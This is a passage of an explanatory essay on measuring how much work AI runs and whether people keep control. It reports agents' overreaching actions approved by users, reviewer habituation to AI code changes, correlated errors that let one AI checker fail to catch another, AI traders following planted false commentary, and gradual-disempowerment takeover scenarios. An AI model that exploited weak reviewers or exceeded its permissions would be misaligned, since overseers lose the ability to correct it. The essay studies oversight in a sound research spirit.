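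Faster research also doesn't necessarily shorten the diffusion lag. Suppose AI would have become able to run a company's purchasing in 2030, and most companies would have let it by 2038. If automated research brings the ability forward to 2028 and adoption to 2037, adoption comes a year sooner, but the lag grows from eight years to nine. Economic indicators would then track AI's abilities less accurately, even though they grew faster.

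The lag would shrink if AI took over the work of adoption, such as connecting old databases, rewriting procedures and testing the result. Agents that shop through ordinary web pages are an early example, because the shop doesn't have to build anything for them. AI can do less about a licensing law or a customer's distrust. The lag could also shrink as in Critch's story, where new automated companies outcompete the old ones, so no existing institution has to change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is weakest against this possibility, although such companies would still need customers, licences and bank accounts.

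So far, the evidence from the wider economy fits the slower view. Business adoption rose by 7 points in a year when the best score on a test of freelance work rose by 39. The lag is already much shorter inside AI companies, since the people who build a model can use it before anyone else. Both sides could therefore be right for a while, with research speeding up at a few laboratories while most offices change slowly.

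### The missing test

Nobody has yet directly tested which measure best predicts whether a function will later run without people. Existing checks mostly test whether exposure scores predict adoption, which is a weaker outcome because a person may still make every decision after AI is adopted.

A proper test would begin with a fixed list of several hundred functions, such as approving refunds, scheduling repairs or negotiating leases, at a representative sample of organisations. For each function, researchers would record several measures on the same day:

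- its exposure score
- the success rate of the best available AI on real examples of the work
- the share of cases in which people already use AI
- the share that AI completes without a person deciding the individual case
- the cost of AI compared with a person, and whether the law requires human approval

They would then publish a fixed ranking of the functions by each measure, and check after one, three and five years which functions AI runs. A function could reasonably count as run by AI if AI decides at least 95% of its cases for six months, with quality no worse than before. Without the quality condition, a measure would get credit for predicting another failure like Robodebt.

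Suppose 20 of 200 functions are AI-run after three years. A random ranking would place about 2 of them in its top 20. If ranking by success rates placed 12 there and ranking by current use placed 7, success rates would be the better predictor over that period. Current use might predict better over one year, because functions that AI already handles in most cases are closest to being AI-run. The list has to include functions that seem unlikely to change. If researchers looked only at functions that AI had taken over, nearly every measure would appear to have predicted them.

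The price and legal data would also help settle part of the dispute over pace. If they predicted when functions switch to AI much better than AI's success rate did, that would support Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. If functions switched soon after AI became good enough, regardless of the law and the organisation's habits, test scores would deserve more attention.

### Which is better for what?

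The best existing measures for early warning are tests of complete, realistic jobs, such as the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tests based on its own work. They can detect an ability before it is cheap, legal or familiar enough for companies to use. They will also give false alarms, because people may keep doing a job for decades after AI becomes able to do it. A false alarm usually does less harm than a late one if the concern is a loss of influence that people might be unable to reverse. This judgement depends on ability appearing before use, and the missing test could overturn it.

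Economic indicators are better in principle for measuring AI's current competence, because they cover whole systems in real use. But the indicator has to count finished work of acceptable quality that AI did without a person deciding each case. Adoption rates, agent hours and output tokens don't do this. Agents' purchases and the EU's records of automated moderation come closer, though they cover narrow activities and provide little information about quality. No such count exists for most of the economy, so any estimate of how much AI can now run has a wide margin of error. The estimate is more likely to be too low where firms have been slow to adopt AI, and too high where they use it without checking the results.

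## Does a larger AI-run share mean less human control?

Even an accurate count of AI-run work would not show whether people had lost control of it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that many proposed measures of disempowerment don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they could still decide what to build, and many would welcome the help. AI could also give some people more control. For example, a small charity that can't afford a programmer might get the software it wants.

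Kulveit and colleagues argue that people still lose influence as AI replaces them and runs more of the economy, since institutions serve people partly because they need their work. They compare a state that no longer needs its citizens' work to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. Strikes also become less effective if an employer can replace the strikers with AI.

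Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because many democracies spend heavily on them even though most do no paid work. But those states still rely on other people's work, so they are weak evidence about a state that needs no human work.

People could lose influence in this way even if every user were happy with AI, and users can also be happy with AI that undermines their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Some users may want to defer to AI, so their approval doesn't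 settle whether these conversations harmed them.

The forum post's claim is compatible with that of Kulveit and colleagues. Programmers may have full control of AI-written code even as society needs programmers less and less. The AI-run share is relevant to that need, but measuring programmers' control requires other tests.

### Overrides and planted errors

The simplest measure of control is how often people override AI's decisions, but it means little unless someone also finds out who was right. A firm can find out by having experts decide a random sample of cases again without seeing what the AI or the reviewer chose. Suppose that at each of two offices, AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong, and reviewers override 50 decisions.

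| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that reviewers override | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Right decisions that reviewers override | 10 of 950 | 45 of 950 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 90 |

Both offices have an override rate of 5%, but Office A's reviewers remove more than half of the errors, while Office B would do better with no review at all. A fall in the override rate is also ambiguous, because the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking its work.

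*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing reviewers more directly by sending them examples they ought to flag. A firm would slip decisions it knows to be wrong into the normal queue, make sure none takes effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. The firm needs a fair number of these decisions to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 9 out of 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%. If they catch 90 out of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%.

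People can do badly on such tests. In one condition of an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% of the overreaching actions that agents asked to take.

Planted errors test only for mistakes the designers can think of. A comment on the forum post adds that oversight can fail even after a reviewer spots the problem, because the organisation fears legal liability or responds too slowly. The test should therefore record whether anyone reverses the decision and how long that takes.

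### Do reviewers still check AI's work?

Reviewers who approve nearly everything without looking have only nominal control. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents on GitHub in 2025. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

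Yu and colleagues think that reviewers probably got used to approving the agents' changes. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents also improved during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, but they found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against better code as the explanation. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate. Planting errors that stay equally hard to spot could settle the question. If reviewers missed more of them as they gained experience, their checking had got worse.

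According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that people who see many confirmation requests start approving them without scrutiny. Microsoft argued for asking people to review only the actions that are uncertain or have a large impact.

Microsoft's approach would raise the AI-run share and could also increase human control. Suppose an employee is asked to approve 1,000 agent actions a day, 40 of them harmful, and catches only 4 of the harmful ones because she barely reads each action. The firm then sends her just the 50 riskiest actions, which include 30 of the harmful ones. She now has time to read them properly and catches 24. The AI-run share has risen from 0% to 95%, and she stops six times as many harmful actions. This works only if the firm can tell which actions are risky.

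A good safety record is weak evidence that people are still checking the AI's work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can be overloaded long before any failure reveals it. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 actions, a reviewer could approve thousands of actions without reading them before anyone noticed.

### Prediction and self-report

Another sign of control is whether people can predict what a system will do. A researcher could show loan officers new applications, ask them what the AI will decide, and compare their answers with its actual decisions. If the AI approves 90% of applications, someone who always guesses "approve" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the system, so only accuracy above 90% is evidence of understanding.

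*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an artist, who has more power if she can create the particular image she has in mind than if she prompts an image generator and picks from the results. She can't predict what the generator will produce, so her work becomes more like a curator's. But being able to predict an outcome isn't enough to control it, just as a passenger can predict when a train will leave without being able to delay it.

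Researchers can also ask people how much control they have. Their answers can reveal obstacles that other tests miss, such as a clerk being reprimanded whenever she overrides the AI, even though she is allowed to. However, people can't report errors they haven't noticed, and the approval ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that they may feel satisfied while handing over judgements they would rather make themselves.

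### POWER and the unlabelled remote control

A more ambitious approach is to define power mathematically. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, did this to study whether AI agents would tend to seek power, but the definition can also apply to people. Their quantity, POWER, is roughly how well someone could achieve a goal, averaged over a wide range of goals:

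POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the person's current situation. A goal gives every possible situation a reward. R(s) is the reward for the current situation, and V(s) is the largest total reward the person could collect from now on, including R(s). The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves only later rewards, and the first factor turns their total into an average per step.

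Suppose someone has to press one button on a remote control, and each button leads permanently to a different outcome. Each goal gives every outcome a random value between 0 and 1. With one button, her POWER is 0.5, the average value of a single outcome. With two buttons, she can choose the better outcome, which raises her POWER to 0.67. With n buttons, her POWER is n ÷ (n + 1), so nine buttons give her 0.9.

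The forum post describes an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without saying what the buttons do. If the remote has nine unlabelled buttons, her POWER is still 0.9, because POWER is calculated as if she makes the best possible choice. But she can only press a button at random, which gives her 0.5 on average, the same as with a single button.

Turner and colleagues recognise this problem. They note that anyone could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to call that the power to win the lottery. They therefore also define a version that uses the best plan the person knows about instead of the best possible plan. If the woman learns what three of the buttons do and chooses among those, she scores 0.75. Once she has read all nine labels, she scores 0.9 with the same remote.

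A company can't calculate either version, because nobody can list every situation it might face or agree on which goals to average over. As a rough substitute, managers could write down 20 changes they might want, such as dropping a supplier or loosening a refund rule, and then test how many they can get the AI to carry out within a week. They should write the list before they know what the AI allows, since otherwise they may leave out changes they have already given up on.

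### Outages and the return to human work

Depending on AI is different from losing control to it. Dependence is how costly or slow it would be to do an activity without AI once AI has taken it over. A hospital depends on electricity, but the power company doesn't decide which patients it treats. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. Still, dependence can undermine control, because a firm that can't work without its AI can't credibly threaten to switch it off.

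A firm can measure part of its dependence on AI by switching off the AI at one branch for a day and counting how much work the staff finish and how many mistakes they make. This drill is less informative about a long outage, because staff can work late or postpone difficult cases for a day but not for a year. To estimate how long a full return to human work would take, the firm would also need to know how many people it would have to hire, how long their training would take, and whether anyone still knew the job well enough to train them.

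The time people would need to take work back from AI could grow even before AI takes over any more of it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in human skills as soon as they think AI will replace human workers. Suppose a law firm stops hiring trainees because it expects AI to draft contracts in five years. Its AI-run share is still zero, but it is no longer training the people who could draft contracts later. The fall in junior hiring at Anthropic could have a similar effect.

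### Do the skills survive?

The closest evidence on outages comes from experiments that take AI away without warning. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three such experiments with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 for the first 12 and then lost it. That group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who never had AI.

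Part of that gap may have come from how Liu and colleagues screened out weak participants, because people with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment they screened everyone before providing AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The people without AI had also had more practice, having just solved 11 problems unaided. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that AI can stop people from gaining a skill than that it erodes one they already have. Participants also faced no penalty for wrong answers or skipped problems, whereas staff in a real outage would have more reason to keep trying.

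Workers also seem to learn less about new tools when AI helps. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library new to them. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant. That group scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The quiz tested whether people could read code and find faults in it, which reviewers of AI-written code need to do.

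A single automation share can't show how much skill people are losing, because that depends heavily on how they use AI. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, with average quiz scores from 24% to 86%. People scored higher when they asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking about the problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, likewise found that later performance depended more on how much people kept reasoning independently than on how often they asked AI for help.

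There is less evidence on whether experienced workers lose skills, and the results of the two main studies conflict. Both studies are about colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors in Poland. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed experienced and inexperienced doctors in Norway before, during and after a period with AI, and reported the results in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). The table covers only colonoscopies done without AI.

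| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 13 |
| Colonoscopies before and after exposure to AI | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection rate before exposure | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Detection rate after exposure | 22.4% | 30.0% |

The Polish result would be serious if AI caused it, because a missed adenoma can become cancer. But the study compared two three-month periods, and the patients may have differed between them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

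The Norwegian study followed each doctor through all three phases and found no significant loss of skill, but it doesn't rule one out. Among experienced doctors, the detection rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, and the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%. AI had not significantly changed these doctors' detection rates while they used it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

### Why self-reported learning can't settle it

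The user survey in Anthropic's June 2026 report found no sign that delegation reduces learning. Overall, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and the share was about the same whether they delegated most of their tasks or only a few. Heavy delegators were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable.

These answers don't show whether people could still do the work without AI. An accountant who hands her spreadsheets to Claude may learn a lot about giving instructions while forgetting how to build a spreadsheet herself. She could truthfully report that she is learning more and that her skills are worth more. Anthropic acknowledges that its data don't rule out skill erosion. To test for it, researchers would have to give the same work, without AI, to people who delegate a lot and people who delegate little, then repeat the test a year later.

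Usage records have a similar gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that they mostly capture people using skills they already have and show little about whether anyone is learning new ones. Firms could benefit from their experienced staff for years before anyone noticed a shortage of successors.

### Two firms with the same AI-run share

Suppose two insurers each settle 10,000 claims every four weeks, and AI decides 60% of them on its own. At each firm, AI gets 300 of its 6,000 decisions wrong. Staff at both firms then look for errors through spot checks, automatic alerts and customer complaints. Firm A keeps its staff practised at deciding claims and records why the AI made each decision. Firm B does neither, and only its software supplier can change the AI's rules.

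| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run share | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong decisions by AI | 300 | 300 |
| Share of these that staff detect | 80% | 20% |
| Share of detected errors that staff can reverse | 90% | 25% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 84 | 285 |
| Changes managers can make within a week | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Claims settled when AI first fails, compared with normal | 70% | 40% |
| Time until people can settle every claim | 4 weeks | 40 weeks |

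If both firms lost their AI and recovered at a steady pace, Firm A would build up a backlog of about 1,500 claims, and Firm B one of about 30,000, or 12 weeks' work. Firm B's managers would therefore find it very hard to switch the AI off, even if they discovered all 285 errors.

Firm A's precautions cost money, so Firm B can charge less. If all of Firm A's customers switched to Firm B and Firm B's error rates stayed the same, the industry's AI-run share would still be 60%, but the number of remaining wrong decisions would rise from 369 to 570. Competition can therefore reduce human control without changing the AI-run share. A regulator could limit this by requiring both firms to pass the same planted-error tests and outage drills.

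Even Firm A's results show only that its managers control the AI. When people settled every claim, the clerks could stop the whole business by going on strike. Now a strike would leave 60% of claims unaffected, so the clerks have lost much of their influence, while the managers have kept theirs.

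## What do the indicators leave out, and how could they be combined?

Planted errors and outage drills test control only at firms known to use AI. Payment records, provider logs and business surveys miss some AI activity and record little of AI's unpaid influence. Even a complete count of AI activity wouldn't show how AI systems behave together.

### Activity that escapes the counts

AI companies use models for their own work, sometimes before they sell them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that a model counts as internally deployed if it does privileged work inside an AI lab, such as doing AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. The paper proposes that developers disclose these models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Some developers already publish usage figures, but Anthropic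 and OpenAI count their agents' working time while Google DeepMind counts code changes, so nobody can add the figures together.

Open-weight models leave even fewer records, because anyone can download them and run them privately. If a hospital uses one on its own server to sort patient records, no AI provider logs the work or gets paid for it. A business survey may record that the hospital uses AI, but not how much. Download counts don't help, since a model downloaded once can process a million records or none.

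Governments also run AI on their own systems, and national accounts usually value public services at what they cost to provide. If a benefits office used AI to process the same claims at half the cost, its recorded output could fall. Armed forces publish even less than civilian agencies about their use of AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink in steps too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority. It suggests tracking military systems over long periods, but outsiders can't do this because the data are secret. An economy-wide estimate should therefore list military use as unknown rather than zero.

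Exchanges between AI systems can make a count too high or too low. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent send 40 messages to agree on one order, a log of requests may list 40 tasks while the payment record lists one purchase. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that classifiers may also fail to interpret such exchanges. If a classifier discarded everything it couldn't label, measured activity could fall while real activity grew. Providers could reveal this problem by publishing the share of traffic that their classifiers fail to label.

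### Influence that nobody pays for

AI can influence what people read and believe without adding much to economic output. The best measured example is text on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

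Programs that detect AI text make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag isn't the true share. A simple correction uses this relationship:

share flagged = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

If a detector catches 80% of AI text, wrongly flags 5% of human text and flags 23% of all pages, the true share of AI pages is 24%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with error rates that vary by language and type of site. They estimated the false-alarm rate partly from pages collected before 2022, when very little text came from AI.

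The 24% figure covers all pages online, old and new. Visokay and colleagues describe a study by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that AI's share of newly published English-language articles rose sharply and then stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Both findings can be true, because AI's share of all pages can keep rising long after its share of new ones levels off. The two studies also cover different kinds of pages.

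Neither share measures how much influence the text has. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, which many other well-connected sites link to, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central ones, such as those of small businesses and clubs. Every page counts equally towards the total, however many people read it, so the 24% probably overstates AI's share of what people read. Some of the pages counted as containing AI text were written by people who used AI only for editing.

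Companionship is harder to measure. Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when more people asked for emotional support. The number of such conversations doesn't show how much anyone relies on them. Sharma and colleagues rated reliance directly, on a scale that starts with people who function normally without AI. At the moderate level, people have difficulty functioning without it and become distressed when it is unavailable. In politics, the volume of use may matter even less. An AI system could draft a decisive clause of a tax law in seconds, and no count of hours or payments would show it.

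### A supply chain with one human step

The importance of AI-run work also depends on where it sits in a process. The table shows an invented maker of baby formula.

| Step | Who runs it | Batches it can handle per day |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | AI | 1,000 |
| Order ingredients | AI | 1,000 |
| Schedule production | AI | 1,000 |
| Approve each batch as safe | A human inspector | 200 |
| Book transport | AI | 1,000 |

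If the steps have equal weight, AI runs 80% of the chain. The inspector does the other 20% but can stop every batch. The chain can ship only 200 batches a day, and making the AI faster wouldn't change that.

Now suppose people run the other four steps and AI approves the batches. The AI-run share falls to 20%, but AI now makes the final safety decision. If it wrongly approves a contaminated batch, no later step will catch the mistake. An AI outage would stop both versions of the chain unless people could take over, so a smaller AI-run share doesn't necessarily mean less dependence on AI.

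Critch's production web requires AI to run all five steps. Going from four AI-run steps to five raises the AI-run share by only 20 percentage points, but it removes the last step that needs a person.

One existing statistic is the network-adjusted private capital share. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) defines it as the part of each dollar spent on a product that ultimately pays for capital instead of labour, counting every supplier along the chain. If the five steps each added 20 cents of value and all the value from the AI-run steps went to capital, the share would be 80%. A share of 100% would mean that production no longer paid for any human work. In July 2026 the highest share in any industry was flat and below its peak from earlier this century, so there was no sign of such a loop closing.

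The statistic still weights each step by its cost. If the inspector's work made up 2 cents of each dollar, the share would be 98%, even though she could still stop every batch. The statistic also combines AI with all other capital, as the national accounts do.

### Do AI systems fail together?

A million copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time. If a million human clerks each misread 1% of invoices independently, together they misread almost exactly 1% each day. If the clerks are instead copies of one model that misreads a new invoice format, they could misread most invoices on the day a large supplier adopts that format. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) describes a shared model as a common exposure that an institution can't remove by adding more agents.

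Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's errors, and ρ is the average correlation between agents' errors. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of their trades that wasn't a response to a share being over- or underpriced. The variance of that part was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were combined. Ten agents would bring it down to about 0.011, so even a million would reduce it only slightly further.

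They also ran simulated markets, in which AI traders brought prices closer to the true value when their information was accurate. When every trader read the same false commentary, which said that the true value was 25% to 30% lower than it appeared, the average pricing error was five to seven times that in a market of random traders. The commentary also told the AI traders to trade on the lower value, so the result partly reflects how readily they followed bad advice. Real markets also have rules that can pause trading, and their information is more varied.

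Using models from different companies may not help much. In Ross and colleagues' scenarios, more capable pairs of models behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference, although there were only 21 pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, but models with shared characteristics also agreed more.

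Similar results come from forecasting, law and mathematics. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the agreement, because they offer few wrong answers and some of those are designed to be tempting.

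Open-ended questions avoid that problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Comparing models two at a time can therefore underestimate how often they all fail together. However, the 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, some of which could be faulty.

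Shared errors also weaken arrangements in which one AI system checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims, it simplifies to:

false claims both accept = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose p, the share of false claims each checker accepts, is 10%. Two independent checkers would both accept 1% of false claims. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, they would both accept 4.2%. At a correlation of 0.26, they would both accept 3.3%, still more than three times the rate for independent checkers.

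These correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of open-weight models from the same family and from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. With that method, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method, the share was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. A firm that has a second company's model review every decision may therefore have much less protection than it expects.

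Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether using one algorithm everywhere is as harmful as many scholars think. For example, they doubt that it makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere. A shared model can also be easier to repair, since one correction can reach every copy. The risk of simultaneous failure remains, but these points are reasons not to treat similarity as harmful in itself.

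An AI-run share measures none of this. Statisticians could also publish the share of AI-run work that depends on each model and each cloud provider, since *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that a few providers could become a single point of failure. But the evidence on shared errors suggests that counting separate models would overstate diversity, so regulators would also need to test the most widely used models on the same difficult cases and record how often the models fail together.

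### When firms have a reason to change the number

Once an indicator affects a firm's income or legal duties, the firm has a reason to change the number without changing the work. Suppose a regulator requires extra audits wherever AI decides more than half of the cases. A lender whose AI decides 10,000 applications a day could hire ten clerks to approve the AI's decisions. Each clerk would have about 29 seconds per application in an eight-hour day. The recorded AI-run share would fall from 100% to zero, even if the clerks approved every decision without reading the application.

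Rewards and requirements can inflate the indicators. A subsidy for using AI would encourage firms to split one task into several AI requests. Reviewers could easily meet a minimum override rate by reversing a few minor decisions each day.

Ross and colleagues describe a similar conflict in American medical billing. A hospital can use AI to write records that maximise its payments, while an insurer uses AI to find reasons to refuse them. As the two systems adapt to each other, the records may become less informative about the care that patients received. The example is theoretical, with no measurements, but records of AI use could become unreliable for the same reason if payments or penalties depended on them.

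Regulators can make manipulation harder by pairing measures that are difficult to manipulate at the same time. If the share of decisions attributed to people rises while the typical review takes three seconds, the rise probably isn't real. Surprise tests with planted errors would also help. Statistical agencies could collect the economy-wide figures separately and keep each firm's answers confidential from regulators, which would give firms less reason to distort them.

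### Three existing collections

Several groups already publish collections of indicators. The table compares three of them.

| Collection | What it covers | How it presents the results |
|---|---|---|
| *Tracking AI Influence* | AI's influence on the economy, culture and society | Key indicators alongside recent news |
| Stanford's *AI Economic Indicators* | US jobs and economic growth, and AI adoption in several countries | Three dashboards, with a rating for each growth indicator |
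| *The Agentic Economy* | Investment, adoption, robots, data-centre electricity and jobs | A table of separate figures |

The website *Tracking AI Influence* addresses the slow-failure scenarios most directly, and is presented as a response to gradual disempowerment. Its stated concerns include governance and companionship, which economic data mostly miss. An increase in the news it collects doesn't necessarily mean that AI has gained influence, because journalists may just have become more interested in the subject.

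Stanford's collection has the most explicit rules. One of its dashboards tracks 12 signs of explosive economic growth driven by AI. The researchers estimate each indicator's trend up to 2019, then simulate the range of values expected if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A current value at or above the 95th percentile of that range counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th to the 95th counts as mild evidence. Values at or below the 20th percentile count as contradictory evidence, and the rest are neutral.

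In July 2026 two indicators were strong, four were mild and six were neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 would be mild or strong by chance, so six is more than expected. But several indicators overlap, such as two that involve software. The two strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue upward trends that began long before current AI. Because the indicators are compared with 2010, an old trend that continues can count as strong evidence.

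Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), another dashboard, uses payroll records from 25,000 US firms. It reports that from November 2022 to April 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Employment of young workers was also weaker in occupations where Claude use was more automated, which suggests that how people use AI may matter more for jobs than how much they use it. But the lab also cites research that attributes a similar decline in junior hiring to remote work.

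In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) distinguish between using AI, building it into regular work and delegating work to it. Their table includes 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024 and a rise in AI use among EU businesses from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. They acknowledge that the adoption figures mostly measure use and don't fully measure delegation. They list three measures for future research: override frequency, the completeness of audit logs and the share of AI-assisted decisions that a person reviews. These missing measures are more relevant to slow-failure scenarios than most of the figures in the table.

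### Average, lowest score or profile?

An average would reduce such a collection to one number, but high scores can hide low ones. Suppose AI can run 50% of office work and 50% of physical work in one country, and 95% and 5% in another. Both countries average 50%, although the second still needs people for nearly all its physical work. Gondauri and Batiashvili also warn that a single index could hide such differences. They outline a weighted index of the friction in coordinating AI agents, but don't calculate it.

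Taking the lowest score instead gives 50% for the first country and 5% for the second. This is useful for judging whether a production web could operate without people, because every necessary step has to work. But it would give little warning in the baby formula chain, where the lowest score would stay at zero until AI took over the inspector's job. It can also mislead when AI needs only one route to influence, since AI that can run only 5% of physical work might still write most of a country's political messages.

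Override rates are a problem for both methods because a fall can be a good or a bad sign, so nobody can decide in advance whether it should raise or lower the combined score.

A profile avoids this by keeping the indicators separate. But it also makes it easier for people to pick whichever indicator supports their view, so researchers should fix the list of indicators and the rules for reading it before they see the data, as Stanford's percentile rules do. A single score is still useful for a narrow question with an agreed scale, but a profile is better for measuring aggregate competence and human control together.

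### Reading one profile

Suppose an invented country reports these figures:

| Indicator | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60% | 62% |
| Share of AI use that people delegate fully | 20% | 35% |
| AI's share of output at current prices | 1% | 1% |
| Override rate for AI decisions | 6% | 2% |

AI-run work has probably grown, despite the flat output share. If the price of AI work stayed the same and delegated uses cost about as much as other uses, AI-run work grew by about 75% relative to the economy (35 ÷ 20). If the price halved instead, people bought about twice as much AI work for the same money, so AI-run work grew to about 3.5 times its earlier level relative to the economy. The high exposure suggests there is room for further growth, but not that it will happen.

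The fall in the override rate is much harder to interpret. The next table shows two possible explanations, assuming that reviewers check 10,000 decisions each year and that every override is correct.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 if AI improved | Year 3 if reviewers check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions by AI | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
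| Wrong decisions that remain | 150 | 50 | 800 |

The same profile fits both a country where AI makes a third as many errors as before and a country where more than five times as many errors get past the reviewers. A reader therefore could not conclude from it that AI has become more competent or that people have lost control, and could not conclude from the flat output share that little has changed.

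It would justify testing reviewers with planted errors, starting where override rates have fallen most, and collecting better data on the price of AI work, but not announcing that the country had passed a point of no return, because nobody has established where such a point lies. *I started with a workplace question*, a forum post about gradual disempowerment, lists thresholds of this kind among the questions researchers still need to work out. But if reviewers turned out to catch 20% of the planted errors, the country would have good reason to restore proper checking before delegating more decisions, wherever the threshold was.
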